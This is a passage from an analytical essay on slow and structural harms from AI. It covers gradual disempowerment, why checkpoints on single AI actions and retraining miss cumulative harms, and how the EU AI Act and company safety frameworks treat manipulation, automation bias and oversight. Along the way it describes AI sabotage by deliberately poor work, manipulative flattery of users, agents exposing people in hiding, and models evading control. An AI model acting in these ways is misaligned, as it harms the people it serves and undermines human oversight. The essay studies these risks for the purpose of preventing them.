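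Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the risk would fall much if one person behaved differently. If it wouldn't, they suggest treating the harm like an avalanche and asking why the slope became so steep instead of what set it off.

Structural risk is broader than either account of gradual catastrophe. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes it as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. The perspective does not imply a particular outcome, whereas Kasirzadeh argues that weakened societies could collapse, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose influence. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes many deliberate crimes, but gradual disempowerment is closer to the railway example because competent people with good intentions could cause it by trying to keep up with their rivals.

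### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts leave out conflict, resistance and collective action. He says they include only self-reinforcing (*positive*) feedback and omit *negative feedback*, in which a change provokes a reaction that limits it. He points out that societies have rarely accepted disruptive technology quietly. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers used a strike to demand rules on AI.

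Jedlička expects people who lose jobs or independence to AI to organise against those whose livelihoods depend on it. He also expects countries to take different paths, because the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and China's Communist Party can tightly control how companies use AI. Fear of very powerful AI might even cause what he calls a "social singularity", an upheaval that redirects or stops the development of such AI before anyone builds it. If he is right, warnings of gradual disempowerment could help prevent it.

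His claim that the accounts contain only positive feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh draws the path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and she leaves open when negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Her scenario also allows for resistance, though she suggests that governments may respond with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, and argue that automated security forces could make both ineffective. Neither paper works out how strong resistance would be or when it would come, though the conclusions of both papers depend on this.

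A simple model with invented numbers shows why the timing of resistance matters. Suppose competition raises AI's share of society's work by 2% a year. Determined resistance would lower it by 5% a year if people still did all the work, and by proportionally less as they do less. Resistance can then reduce AI's share only while that share is below 60%. When AI does 30% of the work, resistance lowers its share by 5% × 0.7 = 3.5% a year, more than competition adds. When AI does 80%, resistance lowers it by only 5% × 0.2 = 1% a year, so AI's share keeps growing.

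In this model, people must resist while AI still does a modest share of the work, but at that stage many of them may be getting richer and see little reason to resist. Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that Jedlička's examples support their second premise. A strike works by withholding labour that an employer needs, so a successful strike today is weak evidence of what people could achieve once nobody needs their labour. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) goes further, arguing that institutions will treat human deliberation as an expensive delay and keep removing it until nobody can contest their decisions. That argument depends on people letting institutions go that far, which Jedlička disputes.

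His critique applies mainly to the last two premises, not the first two. Conflict could stop the failure of one system from spreading to the others, and differences between countries make a worldwide, permanent loss less likely. Kulveit and colleagues answer that countries that restrict AI may fall behind, so the most powerful economies would be those where people have the least influence. They don't estimate how large that disadvantage would be. A rich group of countries might accept somewhat slower growth for decades, as long as it could still defend itself.

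Conflict is also a poor safeguard in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where riots and wars are part of the collapse. Jedlička accepts that resistance could fail and strengthen the people in power, that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest broke out, and that past recoveries don't guarantee another when AI is more intelligent than people. He gives good reasons to think a smooth decline is less likely than the two papers imply, but not to think that people would keep their influence.

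### Evidence for and against

Kasirzadeh supports her hypothesis with a thought experiment and comparisons to other complex systems, such as electrical grids in which the failure of one power station spreads to others. These comparisons show that cascades happen, but not that AI is making societies more fragile, and she calls for simulations and monitoring to investigate this. One useful measure would be how long countries take to recover from blackouts, market crashes and disinformation campaigns. If recovery didn't slow as harms from AI grew, that would count against her hypothesis. A single quick recovery would not, because her hypothesis allows for some quick recoveries.

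Kulveit and colleagues have to extrapolate from history and economic statistics, because no society has ever functioned without human work. Rentier states are the closest comparison, but not all of them support the argument. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, so a state can serve its citizens without depending heavily on their taxes. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, staff its offices and serve in its army.

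Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the process by measuring AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the complexity of legislation and how much democratic procedures still influence outcomes. The best evidence against their argument would be a country where AI did most of the work and voters still won policies that AI companies opposed. A stable share of income for workers would show only that the process had not yet begun.

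Another objection, raised in *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, is that the argument assumes institutions serve people well enough today to correct themselves. If they don't, people have less influence to lose than the argument supposes, but they are also less able to defend it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes survivors as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. The second condition is the hardest to test because nobody can observe it in advance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that the concept still needs a formal definition, and that people might notice the loss of control only after they have given up their authority.

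*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models deskilling mathematically. In its model, people keep their abilities until AI passes a critical level of capability, then lose them abruptly and recover them very slowly. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of their ability in the model. The model makes a lasting loss easier to imagine, but a population can be highly skilled and still have no political power.

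### Why refusing one action would not be enough

The cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario is a high-stakes action. If the attackers used an AI system with a good checkpoint, the checkpoint could stop the attack, and that might give society years to recover. But society would be just as fragile the next day, because layoffs, forged videos and surveillance, each survivable on its own, had already weakened it. A severe storm, a bank failure or an attack without AI could then start the same collapse.

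Gradual disempowerment can happen without a trigger. If a mayor refuses to let the benefits office replace its last caseworkers with AI, residents still have a person to argue with, but they pay more and wait longer for decisions, and neighbouring cities automate anyway. The refusal also doesn't change who pays the country's taxes, serves in its army or writes what its citizens read. Many of the decisions that matter are made by people rather than AI systems, such as an investor's choice of company, a student's choice of degree or a lonely person's choice of companion.

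Anyone could recognise the danger in a single decision to replace all of a country's soldiers and police with machines that never refuse an order, and a parliament that voted against it would preserve an important check on the government. However, a government could reach nearly the same point through hundreds of purchases that each automated one task, such as watching a border or planning patrols. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI's influence to be temporary, because the more money a limit costs, the more reason companies have to evade it. Human review also costs money, so competition gives institutions the same reason to remove the reviewer as to replace any other worker.

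## Two arguments that checking actions is enough

Someone could accept that slow harms exist and still think checking single AI actions will prevent the worst outcomes. The *bottleneck argument* is that every catastrophe requires a large, recognisable action, so guarding those actions is enough. The *correction argument* is that if no single decision can do much damage, people have time to notice mistakes and train the AI system to stop making them. If both arguments were correct, checkpoints would stop the large harmful actions, and retraining would keep the system from repeating the small ones.

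### The bottleneck argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A catastrophe is a large change in the world.
2. A large change requires, at some point, an action with large consequences, such as releasing a weapon, passing a law or handing over control of a power grid.
3. A reviewer can recognise that action before it happens.
4. If the reviewer refuses, the catastrophe doesn't happen.

The second premise matters most because it would justify the assumption behind most checkpoints that every serious harm contains a high-stakes action. It has some support, since societies deliberately concentrate power in formal acts. A bill has no force until a parliament passes it, and a missile stays in its silo until someone with authority orders a launch. Anyone who wants to change a great deal quickly usually needs an act of this kind. Jedlička cites the historian Roland, who compared a new technology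 to an open door. Inventors open the door, but people still decide whether to walk through it, so people can refuse a technology either before it is invented or before it is adopted.

The reviewer can also step in before the final act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes one kind of catastrophe as a chain in which AI contributes to a dangerous process, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, and recovery fails too. Blocking any essential link lowers the risk from that chain, so the reviewer can choose the link that is easiest to recognise, such as an agency's contract with a data broker. But the paper also warns that other routes to catastrophe may remain open after one is blocked.

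### Where the bottleneck argument breaks down

The second premise is false as a general claim about change. Latin turned into French over several centuries, and no speaker took a step worth refusing. A defender could limit the premise to catastrophes, but a permanent loss of human influence would be a catastrophe, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a path to it that includes no disaster. People hand important decisions to AI, their influence shrinks, and eventually they have no realistic way to get it back.

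Even in this chain, handing over decisions isn't permanent as long as people can still overrule the AI, replace it or change the rules. A reviewer could therefore watch for actions that remove one of these options, such as abolishing a right of appeal or dismissing the last employees who can do the work by hand. These actions may do no immediate harm, but a reviewer who knew what to look for could recognise them. This is probably the best version of the bottleneck argument, but it still fails when an option disappears without anyone deciding to remove it, for instance because experienced staff retire or get out of practice.

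Long preparation can also make a decisive action look routine. NASA's decision to launch Challenger was a very clear bottleneck, but the check failed. Managers recognised that a launch needed checking, but they misjudged the danger because they had come to accept damaged seals as safe. A rule that two officials must approve every launch, however ordinary it looks, would help them recognise when a check is needed, but it would not help them judge how dangerous the launch is.

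Sometimes people take the decisive action, and a checkpoint on an AI system does not cover it. A parliament votes or a general gives an order, and the AI has only drafted a briefing. The defender can point out that these institutions have checkpoints of their own, including committees, courts and elections, and these do stop many bad ideas. But they are useful only if the people doing the checking still have sound judgement. If most members of a parliament rely on the same slanted assistant, they may approve a law that they would once have rejected.

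Guarding bottlenecks is still worthwhile, because the fastest and most destructive catastrophes are the most likely to have them. Suppose, for illustration, that sudden catastrophes make up 80% of the risk from AI and gradual ones 20%. Guards that stop 90% of the sudden ones would cut the total risk by 72%. Gradual catastrophes would then make up 20 of the remaining 28 percentage points, or 71% of the remaining risk. Better guards would therefore make people much safer, but a larger share of the remaining risk would come from catastrophes that the guards can't detect.

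Guards also block the fast ways to gain control. If nobody can take over a power grid in one night, anyone who wants to control it has to go slowly, which gives other people more time to notice and respond.

### The correction argument

The correction argument draws on *Low stakes alignment* (2021), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, and care instead about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but its developers keep training it on the new cases, and its behaviour improves before anything irreversible happens.

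Christiano also states this mathematically. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can matter, assuming that every later decision is a good one. Let k be the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions. The system can then do at most about ρk of damage before its developers correct it. Over T decisions, the goal is to do worse than a well-behaved system by no more than roughly:

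ρ × k × √T

If ρ is $1 and k is 100, the limit for a million decisions is 100 × 1,000 = $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. For 100 million decisions it is $1 million, or 1 cent per decision. The average loss keeps falling because the system keeps learning. Mathematicians can prove a limit like this for some simple learning problems, but usually not for neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

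Two conditions in the mathematics exclude much of the harm in the benefits office and the fishing village. First, ρ has to cover the most important decision, not a typical one. In the village, forty extra fish do no damage and the forty-first destroys the stock. That catch is no bigger than the others, but because it destroys the stock, ρ is the value of the whole fishery and the situation isn't low-stakes. Second, the proof assumes that the developers can score every decision correctly. Christiano acknowledges that they can't, partly because the evidence about which decision was best may not arrive for years.

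Christiano offers the low-stakes case as a simpler problem for researchers to solve first, and he doesn't claim that it is safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that every big change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. Good guards at every bottleneck would produce roughly this world. Even there, he writes, things could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people would understand.

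*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It sketches a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset everything. They retrain the agent throughout to keep its share of bad actions low.

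The safety case depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of them are bad, and Z is 20. The agent would then take two bad actions per run on average, too few to ruin the research. But if bad actions from different runs could build on each other, ten runs would be enough to reach 20. Buhl and colleagues therefore require every run to be isolated from the others. They also admit that their checks might miss errors that are harmless individually but harmful together, and they conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

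Isolation is much harder to arrange outside a sealed data centre. The benefits office could reset its agent every night, but that would not help residents who had already given up on their claims.

### What a delay costs

For correction to prevent serious harm, three things must be true:

- People can see the harm while it is still small.
- They can correct it faster than it grows.
- The people who could correct it are still able and willing to.

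The cost of being slow is easy to calculate when the harm is steady. If a system does h of harm per day, people notice after D days, and they need another L days to fix it, the total loss is:

h × (D + L)

In the benefits office, 600 households gave up on claims over 250 working days, an average of 2.4 a day. If the office noticed the problem after 60 working days and took 20 more to change the wording of its letters, 2.4 × 80 = 192 households would have given up by then. Noticing a day earlier or changing the letters a day faster would each reduce that number by 2.4.

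If the harm starts at h per day and doubles every 30 days, the total is:

h × (30/ln 2) × (2^((D + L)/30) − 1)

The same 80 days would now cost about 556 households. The gap widens quickly with longer delays:

| Days until the harm stops (D + L) | Total if harm is steady | Total if harm doubles every 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 30h | 43h |
| 90 | 90h | 303h |
| 180 | 180h | 2,727h |
| 365 | 365h | about 199,000h |

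A real harm eventually stops growing like this because there is no one left to affect. Until then, each further 30 days adds more harm than all the days before it.

Fast growth at least makes the harm easier to see. Suppose an office notices a problem only when the daily harm reaches ten times its original level, h. With a doubling time of 30 days, that takes about 100 days, and the loss by then is about 390h. If the office then needs 30 days to agree on a fix, it loses another 433h. A steady harm would never reach the alarm level, so the office would go on losing h every day for years. People therefore need a way to detect steady harms, whereas with growing harms they most need to act quickly once they know.

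### Whether people can and want to correct

Retraining works only if the developers train towards the right target. If a company retrains its chatbot on user ratings, which can favour harmful conversations, shorter delays won't help.

People also need a reason to act. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models why they may lack one. In its formula, a person's benefit from handing work to AI is the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes, plus a bonus that grows as more people do the same. Suppose a caseworker working by hand produces decisions of quality 90 with one unit of effort, so her benefit is 90. With AI, she gets the same quality for a quarter of the effort, so her benefit is 360 even without the bonus. The quality of the AI-assisted decisions would then have to fall to 22.5 before working by hand looked equally good to her. In the model, quality falls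 as more people delegate, because errors go unnoticed and people lose the ability to judge the results, yet each person can still have a good reason to continue as the overall outcome gets worse.

The people in this model can at least disagree with the AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a group that gradually loses the ability to do that, because people and AI systems learn from each other's opinions. What happens depends on the number of agents N and on two measures of trust between humans and AI, λ₁ and λ₂. The critical point is:

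(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

When the left side was 0.9, the simulated groups moved towards the truth. When it was 1.1, all 15 simulations settled on something false. With 101 agents, raising both trust values from 0.095 to 0.105 would be enough to change the outcome. Simulations are weak evidence about real groups, but the model shows how a small, gradual change in trust could end a group's ability to correct itself without any event that a reviewer could have stopped.

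### Harms that nobody can undo

The correction argument fails completely once a harm is irreversible, because noticing the mistake no longer helps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. If it chooses wrongly, it can no longer get the high rewards by the time it finds out.

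Some common performance measures would count the agent in Hell as a success, because they compare each action with the best one available in its current situation, and in Hell every action is equally bad. A checkpoint can fail in the same way. Once the benefits office has lost everyone who can judge a claim, approving the agent's recommendation may be the best choice available each morning, so a reviewer who looked only at that choice would never find a reason to refuse.

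A low average error rate doesn't rule out irreversible harm either. If each decision has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a system makes the safe choice 99.9% of the time, but its chance of getting through 5,000 decisions safely is:

0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.007

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore study agents that can ask a mentor what to do, much as an agent escalates an action to a human reviewer. They prove that in general an agent that rarely asks is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But they also prove that an agent can become nearly as safe as its mentor while asking less and less often, if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn and an action the mentor approved in one situation is almost as safe in similar ones.

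This result supports checkpoints only for dangers that a mentor would recognise, because the agent learns to be only as safe as the mentor. For example, a manager who approves every $150 order teaches the agent that such orders are safe. The 4,000th order also looks almost identical to the first, unless the agent's description of the situation includes the total it has spent.

*Lock-in* is a less absolute kind of irreversibility, in which people could still change course but find it increasingly hard. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI might make a political regime last for an extremely long time. Rulers have always needed supporters, whose loyalty may waver. AI supporters could stay loyal permanently, and automated armies and bureaucracies would let a ruler depend on far fewer people. Constitutions and scriptures already help institutions survive for centuries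 because people can copy them unchanged, and AI systems could preserve a regime's values in a similar way. Even if citizens noticed the harm on the first day, they might be unable to correct it.

### Slow institutions and resilience

The correction argument looks better if society changes slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

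In medicine, one of their examples, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. This delay supports the correction argument because it gives doctors time to notice side effects before millions of people take a drug. Kapoor and colleagues also want to find out whether testing can be sped up so that patients benefit sooner. Faster testing would still have to leave enough time to find the harms.

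If slow institutions also slow the growth of a harm, they greatly reduce its total. Over 180 days, a harm that doubles every two years adds up to about 196h, compared with 180h for a steady harm and 2,727h for one that doubles every month.

But slow institutions are also slow to correct their mistakes, as the Australian government was with Robodebt. And not every organisation adopts AI slowly. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of critical infrastructure in the United States, and that the ability to guard against the risks is growing more slowly.

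Kapoor and colleagues say that institutions need serious reform, treat alignment as only one of many defences, and call resilience the most neglected, so they don't conclude that checks on AI systems are enough. In the calculation above, a more resilient society can absorb more harm before the damage becomes permanent. A society that can absorb 1,000h has 1,000 days to stop a steady harm, but only about 138 days to stop one that doubles every 30 days. Doubling that limit to 2,000h would add another 1,000 days against the steady harm and just 29 against the growing one. Resilience therefore adds the most time when harm builds up slowly, while a fast-growing harm leaves little time however much a society can absorb.

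## Which of these harms safety rules and company frameworks cover

Checkpoints and retraining miss some slow harms, so someone would have to look for those harms in other ways. Governments can require this by law, and AI companies can commit to it in *safety frameworks*, which are published policies on which dangers a company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them.

To prevent a slow harm, a rule has to name it, give people a way to measure it, and attach a consequence, such as a fine or a delayed release. The table shows whether seven sources meet these three conditions. The European Union's AI Act is its main law on AI, and its code of practice for general-purpose models shows developers how to comply with part of that law. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the risks the company has chosen to track, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the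 company meets its legal duties. The other sources are Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, Anthropic's risk reports of 2026, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026.

| Document | Small steps that add up | Combined information | Influence over conversations | Organisational drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
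| EU AI Act | Counts slow harm, but only from practices it bans | Bans a few uses, with fines | Named, no set measure, fines | Named in part, no set measure, fines from December 2027 |
| EU code of practice | No | Not among its four main risks | Named, developers choose the measure, fines possible under the Act | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No | No | Dropped in April 2025 | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No | No | Named, no set measure, monitoring after release | No |
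| Google DeepMind's framework | No | No | Named, tested, review before release | No |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Only as deliberate sabotage by a model | No | Only as deliberate sabotage by a model | No |
| White House accord | No | No | No | No |

### Influence on users

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and distort people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or difficult social or economic situation. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

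The ban can apply even if the company didn't intend the effect. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, adds that the harm may build up over time. The European Commission's guidelines also include cumulative effects as a factor in judging whether a harm is significant. In principle, then, a regulator could act against a chatbot even if each of its replies is harmless.

In practice, the regulator would usually have to identify a forbidden technique. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the number of manipulative techniques a model used was a poor predictor of how much people's beliefs changed. A chatbot that picks true headlines to match each user's fears might count as deceptive, but a regulator would need many conversations to prove it. A chatbot that lists 37 accurate facts supporting one side of a debate is probably legal.

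The code of practice covers influence more directly, naming harmful manipulation as one of four main risks that developers must assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its description of this risk includes influence on large populations and on people who make high-stakes decisions, and mentions conversations with several exchanges. But the code leaves developers to decide how much influence is too much.

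OpenAI's documents show how much difference a legal duty can make. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four risks to track. The 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
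- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria in its new framework, and that many of its challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The company said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are. In its announcement, it said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the framework's clearer risk categories, while others had concerns.

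A year later, legal requirements led OpenAI to list persuasion as a risk again, under another name. Its governance framework, published in May to explain how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the EU code, includes harmful manipulation as a systemic risk (OpenAI, 2026). However, OpenAI still has no settled way to measure this risk and calls its approach "exploratory". The framework describes three levels of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and it estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the others.

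OpenAI prefers to monitor for manipulation after release instead of testing models beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, because their effect depends on who runs them and how many people they reach. But OpenAI's definition of manipulation concerns "strategic distortion", with influence operations, election interference and coordinated campaigns as examples. Monitors who follow this definition could overlook a chatbot that flatters every user, because the flattery isn't strategic or part of a campaign.

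Google DeepMind's framework goes further by defining a level of manipulative ability at which a model could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of their interactions with it. The company tests for this with experiments on people, and a model that reaches the level needs a safety review before release. But the level applies only if severe harm is likely to follow, so it may not cover a slight political slant across millions of conversations.

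Anthropic's risk reports focus on weapons, automated research and sabotage by the model itself. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes scenarios in which a model does slightly poor work across many safety projects or skews decisions inside a government. Both could involve many small actions that look harmless. But in both, the model is pursuing a goal of its own, so they don't cover a chatbot that flatters a minister because users rated flattery highly during training.

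### Reviewers who stop paying attention

Among these documents, only the AI Act deals directly with reviewers who rely too much on AI. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them. Those people must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act also requires a check on individual actions when a system identifies people by their faces or other biometric data. Two people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

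The Act classes AI that evaluates claims for public benefits as high-risk, so if the benefits office were in the EU, Article 14 would probably apply when its agent recommends decisions, but not when it orders envelopes. The caseworker would have to know about automation bias, and the office would have to give her enough training and authority to overrule the agent. But Article 14 doesn't include a test of whether she is still paying attention, and she could know about automation bias and still go from reading every file to reading one in ten.

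The rule doesn't apply yet. The high-risk requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, that law came into force on 27 July 2026. The new date for systems such as the benefits agent is 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. From then on, a company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, though each EU country decides whether to fine public bodies.

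The same amendment added two bans to Article 5. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says they cover AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026. Lawmakers therefore acted quickly against outputs that a reviewer can recognise one at a time, but gave organisations another 16 months to prepare for the rules on oversight.

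None of the company frameworks covers the risk that customers' reviewers lose their skills or stop reading. The term "loss of control" can mislead here, because OpenAI uses it for a model that people can't reliably direct, change or shut down. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might still be able to shut down any particular model, but the economy, the state and the culture would no longer depend on people.

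### Combined records and small losses

The AI Act bans a few ways of combining information about people. One is social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour over time and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. Another is indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database. These bans apply to the whole practice, so a regulator doesn't need to show that any single lookup was harmful. But they wouldn't stop the benefits agent from working out where the refuge is.

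None of the company frameworks lists the danger of agents exposing people who are anonymous or in hiding. The experiments on anonymous accounts suggest that it could meet several of OpenAI's criteria. Researchers can measure how many people an agent identifies, and identifying them costs much less than it did in 2021. Exposing someone in hiding can also do irreversible harm. But each exposure usually affects one person or family, so only a very large campaign of repression would reach OpenAI's threshold for severity.

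The same problem applies to small financial losses. If each victim lost $4,000, about the average Robodebt demand in Australian dollars, it would take 50 million victims to reach $200 billion.

OpenAI's governance framework has a much lower threshold, but a different condition. It covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident", wording that follows California's law. Robodebt's unlawful debts came to more than US$1 billion, but they were spread over separate demands to hundreds of thousands of people. A lawyer could argue that these were all one incident because they came from the same faulty formula, but that would be harder to argue for losses from thousands of unrelated decisions.

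The White House accord doesn't cover any of the four routes. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats, and to prevent models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee would check whether the controls work. An auditor checking controls against hacking has no particular reason to ask whether a chatbot's users have become more isolated.

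The accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. In December the companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The companies could still include slow harms in those standards, since a promise to monitor "alignment" can cover them.

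### Why slow harms are easy to leave out

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses the term *trajectory neglect* for the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use. It attributes this tendency to safety work that gives priority to vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. For example, someone might repeatedly ask an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply could be sympathetic and plausible, but over many sessions the assistant might keep endorsing the same story and learn which explanations the user accepts. A tester who found no bad reply would be wrong to conclude that months of such conversations were safe.

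Li and colleagues give three reasons why people overlook these harms. The first is that the harms are hard to see. An investigator can copy a dangerous answer and show it to a regulator, but a user who slowly becomes less willing to consider other views leaves no such evidence.

It is also hard to work out what caused the harm. If someone becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have caused the loneliness, the person may have turned to it because they were lonely, or both. In the benefits office, a fall in claims could come from the agent's letters, a new form or an improving job market.

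The third reason is that measurement is difficult. Researchers have to decide which outcome matters, how long to follow people and what to compare them with, and an average can hide harm to a minority. If a chatbot improved the wellbeing of 90% of its users by 2 points and lowered that of the other 10% by 10 points, the average would rise by 0.8 points. Li and colleagues point to a similar pattern in research on social media, where heavier use went with better moods in some adolescents and worse moods in others. But a researcher who checks enough groups for harm will find some that, just by chance, appear to have been harmed.

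These reasons explain part of the table. OpenAI has no levels for manipulation because it is still working out how to assess that risk. But these reasons don't explain why none of the frameworks covers harm from thousands of small purchases, which are easy to count. A likely reason is that companies see overspending as an ordinary business problem for a customer's accountants. The frameworks also grew out of concern about weapons and cyberattacks, so the companies may not have been looking for slow harms.

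Li and colleagues do not treat long use as evidence of harm. Advice is supposed to change what people think or do, and some studies have found that AI companions briefly reduce loneliness. They cite a four-week experiment in which Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation and found no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. A safety assessment therefore has to specify a bad outcome and test whether the AI contributed to it.

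They ask developers to report what their safety evidence covers, including which outputs, patterns of use, groups of people and product settings they tested, and how long they followed users. Product settings matter because a chatbot that remembers earlier sessions may behave differently from the same model without memory. For products meant for regular personal advice or companionship, developers should provide evidence about sustained use before and during release. Independent researchers should have access to suitable data, and users should be able to report a harmful series of replies without identifying a single harmful sentence.

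Such research takes time and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues reply that the evidence should be in proportion to the product, and they don't ask for proof that a product will never cause long-term harm. A tool that converts file formats would need much less study than a chatbot that acts as someone's daily adviser, and developers can try safeguards that are easy to undo while they wait for better evidence. The EU code already requires developers to report how they assessed major risks, so also reporting what they didn't test would take little extra work.

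### The case for narrow frameworks

A company can keep a promise to hold back a dangerous model only if it can tell when the promise applies. Suppose a company promised in its framework not to release a model that weakens its customers' judgement. No test before release could show whether a model would do this, because the effect would depend on how thousands of offices used the model and how they treated their reviewers. The company could interpret the promise however it liked, and outsiders could rarely show that it had broken it.

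Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for technical safety research leaves out structural risks for a related reason, arguing that they often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't create alone. OpenAI also says it sets a high threshold so that the most severe risks get the attention they deserve. A safety team that had to investigate every harm AI might contribute to could miss signs that a model can help someone build a weapon.

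This defence is convincing for organisational drift and the gradual loss of human influence. An AI company can warn customers about automation bias, but it can't decide how many caseworkers a city employs. The defence is less convincing for persuasion, because developers decide how agreeable their models are, and experiments with thousands of people have measured how far conversations move opinions. Google DeepMind's framework also shows that a company can set a capability level for manipulation and test for it.

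Difficulties with measurement also don't explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion altogether. Its framework has a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. The list includes a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, a capability for which OpenAI considers the threat model immature. OpenAI could have moved persuasion there, which would have committed it to further research but not to delaying any release. The April 2025 version of the framework is still current, although OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that a revision is coming.

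Defenders can also point to laws outside the safety frameworks. EU data protection law limits how organisations can reuse personal data they collected for another purpose, which could restrict the lookups that revealed the refuge. Consumer law covers misleading sales talk, and courts can overturn unlawful decisions by public bodies. A "No" in the table is therefore not necessarily a gap in the law, but other laws have gaps too, as the US government's purchases of location data show.

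Many of these laws also depend on people knowing that someone has harmed them. Robodebt's victims could bring a class action because each had received a demand for money. The 600 households that gave up on their claims received only a polite and accurate letter, so they would have no obvious reason to complain.

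## Measures that would have to cover what checks on actions miss

When people don't know they have been harmed, someone else has to look for the harm without waiting for a complaint. Bank regulators, census statisticians and environmental agencies have tried to limit totals that build up from many small parts. Their experience suggests what similar measures for AI would require and how they could go wrong.

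### Adding up a day's cash

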